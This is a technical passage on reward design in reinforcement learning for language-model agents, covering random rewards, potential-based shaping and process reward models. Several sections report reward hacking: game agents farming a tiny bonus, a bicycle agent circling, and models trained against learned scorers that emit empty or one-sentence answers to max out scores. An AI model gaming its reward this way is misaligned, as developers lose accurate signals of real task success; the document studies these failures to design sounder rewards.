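Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model did so for any problem. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 problems and that random rewards helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

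To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the memorised answers to particular layers of the Qwen2.5-Math models. Manipulating those layers lowered scores on contaminated benchmarks but did not affect scores on clean ones.

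Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations. Wu and colleagues suggest that a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours. But contamination can't be the full explanation, because in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a smaller Qwen-Math model that may also have been contaminated gained little.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose instead that a model gains from random rewards if it is already good at the training problems. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts are correct. They define damage as the credit that correct attempts lose when random rewards replace correct ones, and its expected value is

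$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 attempts, the damage is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are correct. A strong model therefore suffers less damage, which fits its smoother training curves. However, the formula also gives 1.75 when only 2 attempts are correct, so low damage does not by itself identify a strong model. The formula also doesn't explain why any model should improve, since random rewards give correct attempts no extra credit on average. Chen and colleagues add that less of a strong model's damage comes from rewarding wrong answers, but this too explains only a smaller loss.

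The experimental support comes from a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. This shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen, but it does not rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama and the stronger model were exposed to MATH-500 problems in training.

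Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) challenge all three explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers to newly generated arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's general training, and the other from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selective data.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
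|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Memorised answers can't easily explain gains on new problems. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference between the checkpoints either, because both checkpoints learned from the same answers. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later checkpoint had abilities it did not yet use reliably, and that even random updates could bring them out.

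Results varied very widely between runs. One run of the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80%. When that checkpoint trained on its own fresh attempts, four of the eight runs reached 59% or more and produced most of the average gain of 26.8 points. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. This looks much like drift, with some runs happening to find a better way of answering. It may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw unstable training, if they ran only a few seeds.

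The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rewards can improve a model trained on a narrow set of mathematics problems and degrade one trained on a broad mix. The narrow sets had 100 prompts and the broad ones 10,000, so repeated prompts could account for some of the difference.

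In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi called the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Several causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model. The dispute matters less to a developer investigating a habit than the experiments' shared finding that a behaviour can spread, and test scores can rise, when the reward contains no information about either. *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends random rewards as a standard control.

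### Three rewards for a small search agent

Changing the shape of a reward can alter how an agent works as much as how often it succeeds. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool, in at most ten turns and 8,192 tokens. They compared three rewards:

- **Exact match** pays 1 if the answer matches the reference word for word and 0 otherwise.
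- **Word overlap** pays partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference.
- **Word overlap with a floor** also pays 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

They trained each version with three seeds. The untrained model answered 9.2% of the test questions correctly.

| Reward | Best accuracy within 180 steps, by seed | Best accuracy in the longest run | Attempts without an answer |
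|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1%, 26.4%, 24.9% | 31.8% | 22.8% |
| Word overlap | 31.3%, 28.3%, 31.8% | 35.2% | 12.7% |
| Word overlap with a floor | 32.2%, 29.2%, 30.8% | 30.9% | 5.0% |

Within 180 steps, the exact-match reward gave the lowest accuracy with all three seeds, even though accuracy was measured by exact matches. If the choice of reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last all three times with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$, or about 4%. The chance that one of the three rewards would come last every time is 11%. When the third seed's runs continued to about 310 steps, exact match overtook word overlap with a floor, so it may only be slower to improve at first.

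Removing a single term, the floor, lowered the score by 0.9 points with two of the seeds and raised it by 1.0 with the third, so a developer who ran one seed could have concluded either that the floor helps or that it hurts. Jayadas and colleagues also used the test questions to pick each run's best checkpoint, which inflates all the scores, possibly some more than others.

Tool use followed a different pattern from accuracy. In the longest run with the word-overlap reward, the agent dropped from 6.6 tool calls per question to 3.4 and from 6,435 tokens to 3,694. With the exact-match reward, it ended at 6.2 calls and 6,031 tokens. None of the rewards depended on length. Fewer calls did not make the agent more accurate, since in seven of the nine runs the checkpoints with more calls tended to score higher.

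Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the token limit acts as a hidden length penalty. An attempt that hits the limit has no answer and scores 0. With partial credit, a roughly right answer scores above 0, so the agent learns to finish. With exact match, a wrong answer also scores 0, so the incentive to finish is weaker. The evidence is correlational, but the explanation fits the rates of unanswered questions. Among attempts that did finish after two searches, the exact-match agent was the most accurate on questions that need several facts, at 38.6%.

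*Cliff* (2026) reports that GRPO lengthens a model's answers exactly when the model's correct attempts are longer than its incorrect ones. A change in run length therefore doesn't show that the reward itself favours long or short runs.

### An ablation for the bug-repair agent

Suppose the untrained coding agent lists the files in 70% of its attempts, and after one training run it does so in 95%. To find out why, the developer trains it again from the same starting point with four different rewards:

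- **Final test only:** 1 for a working repair and 0 otherwise.
- **Step cost:** the same, but a working repair loses 0.01 for each turn.
- **Listing bonus:** the final test plus 0.05 if the agent lists the files, paid once per attempt.
- **Random reward:** a coin toss for each attempt.

The step penalty applies only to successes so that the agent can't gain by giving up early, as the one-turn agents in EvoTrainer apparently did. A repair that takes twenty turns still earns a reward of 0.80.

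The earlier models of how habits form predict different listing rates:

| Account of the habit | Final test only | Step cost | Listing bonus | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 70% on average, runs far apart | Falls below 70% | Near 100% | 70% on average, runs far apart |
| Clipping bias | Above 70% | Lower than with the test alone | Near 100% | Above 70% |
| Head start | Above 70% | Rises, then falls | Near 100% | About 70% on average |
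| Company of a useful step | Above 70% | Rises, then falls | Near 100% | About 70% on average |
| Leftover | Above 70% | Rises, then falls | Near 100% | About 70% on average |
| Locked-in or useful | Above 70% | Almost as high as with the test alone | Near 100% | About 70% on average |

The bonus is worth including because it tests whether training can change the listing rate at all, although it can't distinguish between the accounts. If the rate reaches 100% and the agent repairs as many bugs as before, the extra listings are at least harmless. Stopping the bonus halfway through some of these runs would also show whether the habit persists without it.

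Three accounts make effectively the same predictions, so the developer needs other evidence to distinguish them. If the habit comes from a head start, it should reverse when a changed prompt makes the agent start with listings in only 30% of attempts. If the listing merely accompanies reading the error message, its rate among attempts that read the message should stay constant. If the listing is a leftover, forcing it on an early checkpoint should raise the success rate, but forcing it on the final one should not. Forbidding the listing during training distinguishes a locked-in step from a useful one.

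The step cost takes time to work, so the developer should continue training well after the agent has become reliable. While half the attempts fail, the 0.01 cost of an extra turn is as hard to detect as a 1-percentage-point change in the success rate, which takes $4/0.01^2 = 40{,}000$ attempts. Once every attempt succeeds, rewards differ only by run length. If run length has a standard deviation of five turns, detecting one extra turn takes about 400 attempts.

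### How many runs, and what to log

Detecting a difference $\Delta$ in listing rate between two rewards 80% of the time takes about $16\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the listing rate between runs. With $\sigma = 15$ points and $\Delta = 20$, that is nine seeds per reward, or 36 runs for all four rewards. The 15 points is a guess, so a pilot should estimate $\sigma$ first. Using the same nine seeds for every reward would remove some of the noise, because the agents would see the bugs in the same order. Nine more runs of the random reward with a single update per batch would separate clipping bias from chance.

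For every checkpoint, the developer should record:

- the listing rate, at the opening and anywhere in the attempt;
- the success rate with and without a listing, on bugs kept out of training;
- turns, tool calls and the share of attempts that hit the turn limit;
- each reward term separately;
- entropy, the share of tokens that clipping affects, and the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

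Jayadas and colleagues did not log how much rewards varied within groups, so they could not test their main explanation for the weakness of exact match. The total reward is no substitute for the success rate. In their longest runs, training with the reward that had a floor produced the highest total reward but the lowest share of exact matches, because wrong answers in the right format still earned reward.

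The method used to measure success also needs checking. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) graded the same saved answers with several scorers. On mathematics, the scorers agreed on each model's gain to within 1.1 points. On programming, two language-model judges accepted an answer from the untrained model on over 95% of the problems, which left little room to measure improvement. For two runs that differed only in their seed, the gains were 0.48 and 1.43 points under one judge and 0.71 for both runs under the other. Fetanat also found that the program for testing code had never run some of its tests, and withdrew the results that depended on it.

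### Why the effects of reward terms do not simply add up

An ablation measures the average effect of a reward term over a whole training run. It can show that agents trained with a step penalty list the files less often, but not whether listing them in a particular attempt helped fix the bug. Testing this requires restarting or changing that attempt.

The effect of one reward term also depends on the others. For example, in a group of eight attempts, four might list the files and earn the 0.05 listing bonus. If four attempts succeed, two with a listing and two without, the average GRPO score of the listing attempts is only about 0.05. If all eight succeed, the bonus is the only difference in their rewards, and each listing attempt scores +1. The bonus therefore has twenty times as much effect on the score once the agent has learned to repair the bug. Anything that speeds up that learning,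 such as partial credit for tests passed, also makes the bonus matter sooner.

Removing the bonus may then have a large effect if the reward includes partial credit and almost none if it doesn't. To measure this interaction, the developer has to train agents with both terms, with each term alone, and with neither.

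## How are process rewards built, and how do they go wrong?

The listing bonus is a very simple process reward, since the developer picked one kind of step and rewarded it. Most process rewards try to judge how good each step is, which can mean whether it is correct, whether a reader approves of it, or whether it makes success more likely. An opening file listing can contain no mistake and seem sensible to a reader, but still be useless if the agent would have repaired the bug just as often without it.

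### What a step score measures

| Source of the score | What it measures | Likely score of a needless file listing |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Whether the step is correct | High |
| Success rate of continuations | The chance of success after the step | Same as before the step |
| A model acting as judge | Whether the step looks good to a reader | High |
| A rule that the environment checks | Whether a chosen event happened | Whatever the rule pays |
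| Information gained | How far the reply narrows down an unknown | Above zero if the names were new |
| Preferences between attempts | Whether the step is typical of better attempts | About zero, unless it accompanies useful steps |

Human labellers read solutions and mark each step right or wrong. Labelling is slow, so developers use the labels to train a process reward model, which scores new steps. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built such a model from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and PRM800K, a public collection of human judgments on mathematical steps.

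One way to score a step is to restart the model several times from just after it and measure how often the continuations succeed. A wrong step scores well if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step scores badly if the problem is very hard. VinePPO corrects for the problem's difficulty by comparing the success rates of restarts from before and after the step.

A judge model can evaluate a step, as GPT-5 Nano did when it penalised unnecessary tool calls. The agent can also judge itself. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Guide, in which the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. Training converts the assessment into a score of +0.1, 0 or −0.1.

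A rule can check whether a program compiled or a tool call ran without an error. Such checks reliably detect the event, but the developer has to assume that the event helps complete the task. Developers who reward information gain assume that learning something helps. If eight files are equally likely to contain the bug and the error message rules out six, the agent gains $\log_2(8/2) = 2$ bits. But a file listing can provide many new names that are irrelevant to the repair.

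Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid scoring steps directly. Their method, iStar, trains a second model to prefer the better of two whole attempts, for example a success over a failure. It then scores each action by

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's recent policy and $\beta$ sets the scale. If the second model gives a listing a probability of 0.6 and the agent gave it 0.5, the score is $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$ with $\beta = 1$. If both give it 0.5, the score is zero.

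Liu and colleagues show that this training defines a reward for every step. However, the probability of preferring one attempt to another depends only on the difference between their total scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{(1)} - \sum_t r_t^{(2)}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Many ways of dividing a total among the steps fit the same preferences, so the result does not guarantee that the useful steps get the credit. For example, a listing that usually accompanies a useful step can still score well.

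### A bonus for reading files

Suppose the developer pays the bug-repair agent 0.1 for each file it reads, in addition to 1 for a working repair. Ten needless reads are then worth as much as a repaired bug. Over twenty turns, the agent has these options:

| Behaviour | Bonus | Repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read three files, edit and submit | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Read a file on every turn | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
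| Read for 18 turns, then edit and submit | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

Editing and submitting take two turns, in which the agent could have earned 0.2 by reading. If its repairs work with probability $p$, attempting one raises its expected reward only when $p$ is above 0.2. A weak agent therefore does best by reading until it runs out of turns. A strong agent does best by making fifteen needless reads and then repairing the bug. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 lowers the threshold to 0.02, but the strong agent still gains from the extra reads.

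A very small bonus disrupted training in a video game. Iskander, Alonso and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions*, trained agents for a skating game in which a team carries a ball through checkpoints and then scores. The agents earned 2 for each point scored. To encourage skating on the arena's walls, the developers added a bonus of at most 0.003 for the player with the ball, depending on how high the player was. The agents learned to collect this bonus and stopped playing the match.

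Although one point was worth about 670 payments of the full bonus, the agent received the bonus immediately, whereas scoring required a long sequence of moves. Iskander and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference. Training episodes also ended after one goal, so scoring would have stopped further bonuses. A bonus for passing failed in the same way. When agents were rewarded only for checkpoints and scoring, and penalised when the other team earned those rewards, they learned both behaviours anyway and used the walls to avoid opponents.

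In an older example, from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on part of every lap. Klassen (2016) quotes the experiment in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward design.

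### Rewards that cancel out

The bicycle would have gained nothing from circling if riding away had cost as much as riding back earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule, potential-based shaping. The developer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replaces the reward $r$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

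$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the added terms over an attempt telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state always has a potential of zero, shaping adds exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$ to each attempt's return, whatever the agent did. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states yields a net benefit.

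Setting the potential to 0.1 times the number of files read puts the file bonus in this form. Each read still earns 0.1 immediately, but the potential drops to zero when the attempt ends, which takes back the whole bonus. Twenty reads therefore earn 2.0 and then lose 2.0.

Shaping also leaves the comparison between actions unchanged. The value of each action becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

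Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, not only the best one. A useless step therefore has an advantage of zero before and after shaping.

Shaping can change how soon the agent gets feedback. In the four-step repair from the critic example, the critic's predictions can serve as potentials. They are 0.50 at the start, 0.50 after the listing, 0.60 after reading the error message and 0.90 after the edit. The agent then gets 0, +0.10 and +0.30 immediately after the first three steps. For the last step, it gets $1 - 0.90 = +0.10$ if the repair works and −0.90 if it fails. The totals are +0.5 and −0.5, each 0.5 below the original rewards of 1 and 0.

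This helps only if the training method uses the timing. GRPO with one score per attempt does not. Every attempt in the group starts from the same state, so shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from each score, and this cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If the method weights each step by the sum of the rewards that follow it, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s_t)$ from that sum, which serves as a baseline. A poor potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora proves that for Q-learning, an older method that stores an estimate of each action's value, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the initial estimates.

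Ng and colleagues also prove that any change not of this form, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the developer knows more about how that environment works.

### The ordering condition

In a particular task, other step rewards may also be safe. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, a paper about what they call agentic in-context learning, give the exact condition. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far in an attempt. Let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h)$ be the actions that can lead to the highest total process reward from there, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h)$ those that can lead to the best expected result. The best behaviour under the process reward is always also best for the result if and only if

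$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h$$

The condition concerns totals, so a misleading score on a single step can be harmless. If a guess at the repair earns 0.3 and leads nowhere, while reading the error message earns nothing now but leads to a reward of 1, reading still has the higher total. But if a good and a bad action have the same process total, an agent can choose the bad one without losing any process reward. Wu and colleagues also warn about scores based only on the latest reply, which could reward a search for something the agent had already found ten turns earlier.

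A bonus that teaches a useless habit can satisfy this condition. If the agent can repair the bug equally well with or without listing the files, a bonus that makes it always list them first is allowed, because doing so doesn't worsen the result. The original file bonus also passes if a perfect repair is always possible in the last two turns, because the agent then earns the highest total by reading for 18 turns before repairing the bug. The condition describes the best possible behaviour, which training may not find. An agent whose repairs rarely work can still learn to keep reading files until time runs out.

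### A two-step example

Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, use step rewards that add up to the final result. Their model sees a picture and writes a program in TikZ, a drawing language, to reproduce it. After the program runs, the model sees the resulting picture or a failure notice and writes a second version. The environment scores both versions by their similarity to the target, giving $S_0$ and $S_1$, with zero for a program that fails to run. The rewards are

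$$r_0 = S_0, \qquad r_1 = S_1 - S_0, \qquad r_0 + r_1 = S_1$$

The first version gets credit for all the reward that follows, $S_1$, and the correction gets credit for the improvement, $S_1 - S_0$. This is potential-based shaping of a single final reward $S_1$, where the potential is zero at the start and end and $S_0$ between the two steps.

Rewarding the first draft for the improvement would favor bad drafts. If two drafts score 0.3 and 0.7 and both end at 0.8 after revision, the worse draft would get a reward of 0.5 and the better one only 0.1. Rewarding the correction for the improvement avoids this problem because the first draft's score, $S_0$, is already fixed when the model starts revising.

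After two-step training, the model's first drafts ran successfully 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% after a similar amount of extra GRPO training on single drafts. The two-step model was also trained to revise, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the credit rule.

### What happens when an agent trains against a learned scorer

Learned scorers are least reliable on work unlike their training data. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a scorer's ratings with the correctness of final answers. The ratings matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500, but many correct solutions got low scores on a harder collection. The same problem can develop during an agent's training, when it starts to take steps unlike those in the scorer's training data.

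Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how much two public scorers depend on a solution's meaning. Removing the question lowered the scores by only 0.07 on average for a scorer from the Qwen family and 0.20 for one called Skywork, so neither scorer's output can depend strongly on whether the steps answer the question. Rewording the solutions changed the scores by 0.02 or less on average, which suggests that the scorers are not sensitive to style.

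That insensitivity did not last under training. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME 2024 competition, with step scores as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics:

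| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

The rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so this part came from phrasing that raised the score. The rest survived rewording, but it can hardly reflect much better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems was very low. Tiwari and colleagues describe the resulting solutions as elaborate but flawed, and their appearance of diligence raised their scores.

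With the Qwen scorer, the model learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The score reached 1.0 because this scorer checks for errors and the sentence contains none, but accuracy fell to zero.

These problems were much too hard for a small model, so even a perfectly accurate reward might not have helped it learn much. The experiment shows that scores can rise without any progress, but we can infer little from it about training on problems the model can sometimes solve.

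### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

An attempt has many step scores, and the usual method in reinforcement learning is to add them up. This lets good steps compensate for a fatal one, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. It also rewards padding whenever a filler step scores above zero:

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
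|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, with four filler steps | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −0.5 | 3.4 | −0.5 |

When the step scores are summed, the padded wrong attempt scores higher than the correct one. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in mathematics. In one of their examples, the model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then a solution with mistakes. Summing the scores made the thinking more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, so the model learned to think about problems without solving them.

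Their method, PURE, uses the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. In the wrong attempt above, the three scores become about 0, 0 and −0.5. Every step up to and including the mistake gets a return of −0.5, and any later step gets zero. Adding filler steps no longer increases the return, because an extra step can never raise the minimum score.

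In training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, summing the scores led to collapse by update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five sets of math problems, down from 39.5% before training. Using the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 updates and raised the average to 49.3%. A learned scorer can therefore improve a model, depending on how training combines its scores.

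But the run that used the minimum failed too, at update 270. The model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer reads from left to right, so it rates such a line as a harmless opening before it is clear that no solution will follow.

Using the minimum step score discourages padding but also encourages omission, because each added step is another chance for a bad score. If each step of a sound solution has a 95% chance of a good score, independently of the others, a one-step answer avoids a bad score 95% of the time and a twenty-step solution only 36% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues also used the minimum with the Qwen scorer, which helps explain the one-sentence answers.

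Scoring an attempt by its lowest-scoring step is also a problem for agents, because they can often undo a mistake. If a coding agent edits the wrong function, notices its mistake and goes on to fix the bug, the bad edit still determines the score for the whole attempt.

The choice of baseline can also distort the number of steps. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average score from each step's score, solutions with more steps lost more than shorter ones with the same total. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, so the scorer had no separate steps to compare.

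### Tying step scores to the result

A simple safeguard is to give step rewards only if the task succeeds. With the file bonus, an agent that reads for twenty turns and repairs nothing would then get 0 instead of 2.0. A successful agent would still get 2.8 with 18 reads and 1.3 with three, so the rule removes the incentive to abandon the task but still rewards unnecessary reads.

Liu and colleagues recommend tying step credit to final success, but iStar does so only loosely. It standardises the results of whole attempts and the scores of individual steps separately, then adds them:

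$$A_t = A_{\text{attempt}} + \alpha A_{\text{step}}$$

If $\alpha = 1$ and a failed attempt scores −1, a step in that attempt that scores two standard deviations above average gets $-1 + 2 = +1$, so training reinforces the step despite the failure.

The evidence for this design is an ablation on WebShop. Adding the step scores directly to the final reward gave 81.3% success, while standardising them separately before adding them gave 89.1%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Over three runs, the full method averaged 86.5%, so the real gap may be smaller. The ablation also doesn't test withholding step credit from failed attempts.

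iStar does not need a checkable answer, because any ranking of attempts will do. Liu and colleagues also tried it on simulated conversations, which a judge model scored from 0 to 10. In the harder ones, the average rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper describes these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points.

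VeriGate uses the result in nearly the opposite way. When a group contains both successes and failures, it trains with ordinary GRPO. It uses the step scores only when every attempt fails, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and on 82.9% in a harder set. To credit a step in these cases, VeriGate adds the step's score to all later ones and compares the sum with the average of these sums over the whole group.

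The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. GRPO alone reached 24.8%.

| Use of the step scores | On every problem | Only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one score per attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Credited step by step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Restricting the scorer to groups of failures mattered more than how the scores were combined. This is good evidence that the step scores did harm when they replaced a reliable check. The gain over GRPO is modest, at 3.0 percentage points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. (The paper's 20% and 12% are averages of relative gains.) About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one set of competition problems.

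Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate's credit stays the same if a habit adds the same constant to all the sums or rescales them. The proof does not cover a phrase that adds 0.1 to every step's score, which raises the last sum of a twenty-step attempt by 0.1 and the first by 2.0. Longer attempts can still gain from such a phrase. VeriGate also relies on the scorer for the hardest problems, where the scorer's ratings are least accurate.

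In a test on such problems, the models got almost every answer wrong, whichever method was used to train them. The model trained only on step scores got 0.51 from the scorer used in training but 0.03 from a different one, while the VeriGate model got 0.20 and 0.14. The smaller gap suggests that the VeriGate model fitted the training scorer's quirks less closely, though its answers were correct no more often.

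Cheng and colleagues kept the step scores on every problem and added checked answers for a tenth of them, about 800 of 8,000. This prevented the collapse into empty answers in their main experiment. Most of the gain in final accuracy came from a set of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, so the stable training is stronger evidence than the accuracy gain. But when they trained another model with the step scores weighted twice as heavily, long and repetitive answers began to pass the answer check at update 361, and training collapsed within five updates.

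### Updating the scorer as the agent changes

A scorer can also learn from the agent's latest attempts. iStar updates its second model throughout training, so the scorer continues to train on the kinds of steps the agent now takes. This should reduce errors on unfamiliar steps, but the main ablations don't include a frozen scorer, so they don't show how much the updates contribute.

In Self-Guide, the same model acts and scores its actions, so the scorer improves along with the agent. At full weight, ten approving assessments add as much reward as one success. Wang and colleagues point out that the assessment reward is not potential-based, so they use it only for part of training. Its weight is zero for the first 40 updates, rises to 1 by update 50, stays there until update 70 and falls back to zero by update 80.

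With a 4-billion-parameter model, success on simulated household tasks was 86.7% with GRPO, 91.4% when the agent also wrote assessments without being rewarded for them, and 96.9% when it was rewarded for them. On WebShop, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing an assessment before acting. First teaching the agent to write assessments from stored examples did not reliably help later training, which gives some support to letting it learn to assess and act together.

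An agent that earns reward for approving its own work has an incentive to approve too often. Phasing out the reward removes the incentive, but the agent may keep the habit.

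## When do process rewards train better agents than outcome rewards?

Researchers first compared the two kinds of reward on mathematics word problems. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models trained on step-by-step feedback, and needed fewer labels. However, the models trained on final answers more often reached a right answer through wrong steps. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained two verifiers (models that judge solutions), one on human labels for every step and one on final answers. Each verifier picked the solution it rated best from 1,860 solutions to each problem. The verifier trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the verifier trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive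 retraining* (2023) equates this relative gain of 8% to about eight times as much training compute.

DeepSeek took the opposite course in January 2025. Its R1 model learned reasoning mainly from automatic checks of final answers, and the company gave three reasons for avoiding step scores. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to check, since automatic labels are unreliable and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned scorer invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more resources. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth their compute in large-scale reinforcement learning.

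### Choosing answers and training a policy

These findings are compatible, because Lightman and colleagues used step scores to choose among finished answers and did not train the policy on them. Scoring errors do less harm in choosing than in training. If a scorer wildly overrates one answer in a thousand, a set of 16 will include an overrated answer on only 1.6% of problems. If the policy trains against that scorer, every such answer earns a high reward and becomes more likely, so most answers can eventually exploit the error. Choosing from a very large set carries a similar risk, because a set of 1,860 contains at least one overrated answer 84% of the time.

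In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried both uses with agents that analyse data by writing code. They first tested scorers built for general reasoning or mathematics. ThinkPRM, one of these, raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0% when it chose among 16 attempts, but none of these scorers beat a simple majority vote.

The scorers made two kinds of mistake. They missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, the agent reported a map with a shaded risk zone that the code had never drawn. They also penalized useful exploration, such as when an agent guessed a column name and learned the right one from the error message.

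Qiu and colleagues therefore trained their own scorer, DataPRM, on more than 7,000 labelled examples. It can run code to check the agent's work, and it has a separate score for mistakes that the agent can correct. Using DataPRM to choose among finished attempts improved results by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from DataPRM reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, ahead of agents trained on outcome rewards alone. Step scores can therefore help train an agent as well as choose among its answers, but here that required a scorer made for the task.

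### Partial credit for a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report the clearest recent gain for process reward in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. All versions used GRPO with five attempts per problem and 580 training steps. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for very long answers. Three more versions mixed the two rewards.

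| Weight of the process reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Average difference from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (outcome only) | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 steps |
| 10% | 49.30% | not reported | not reported |
| 50% | 57.40% | not reported | not reported |
| 90% | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 steps |
| 100% (process only) | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 steps |

With 1,319 test problems, the ten-point gap between the pure rewards is far too large to come from the choice of questions, though chance differences between training runs could contribute to it. The rise from the untrained model's 33.13% to 64% overstates what training added, because the untrained model had to answer immediately while the trained models could reason first.

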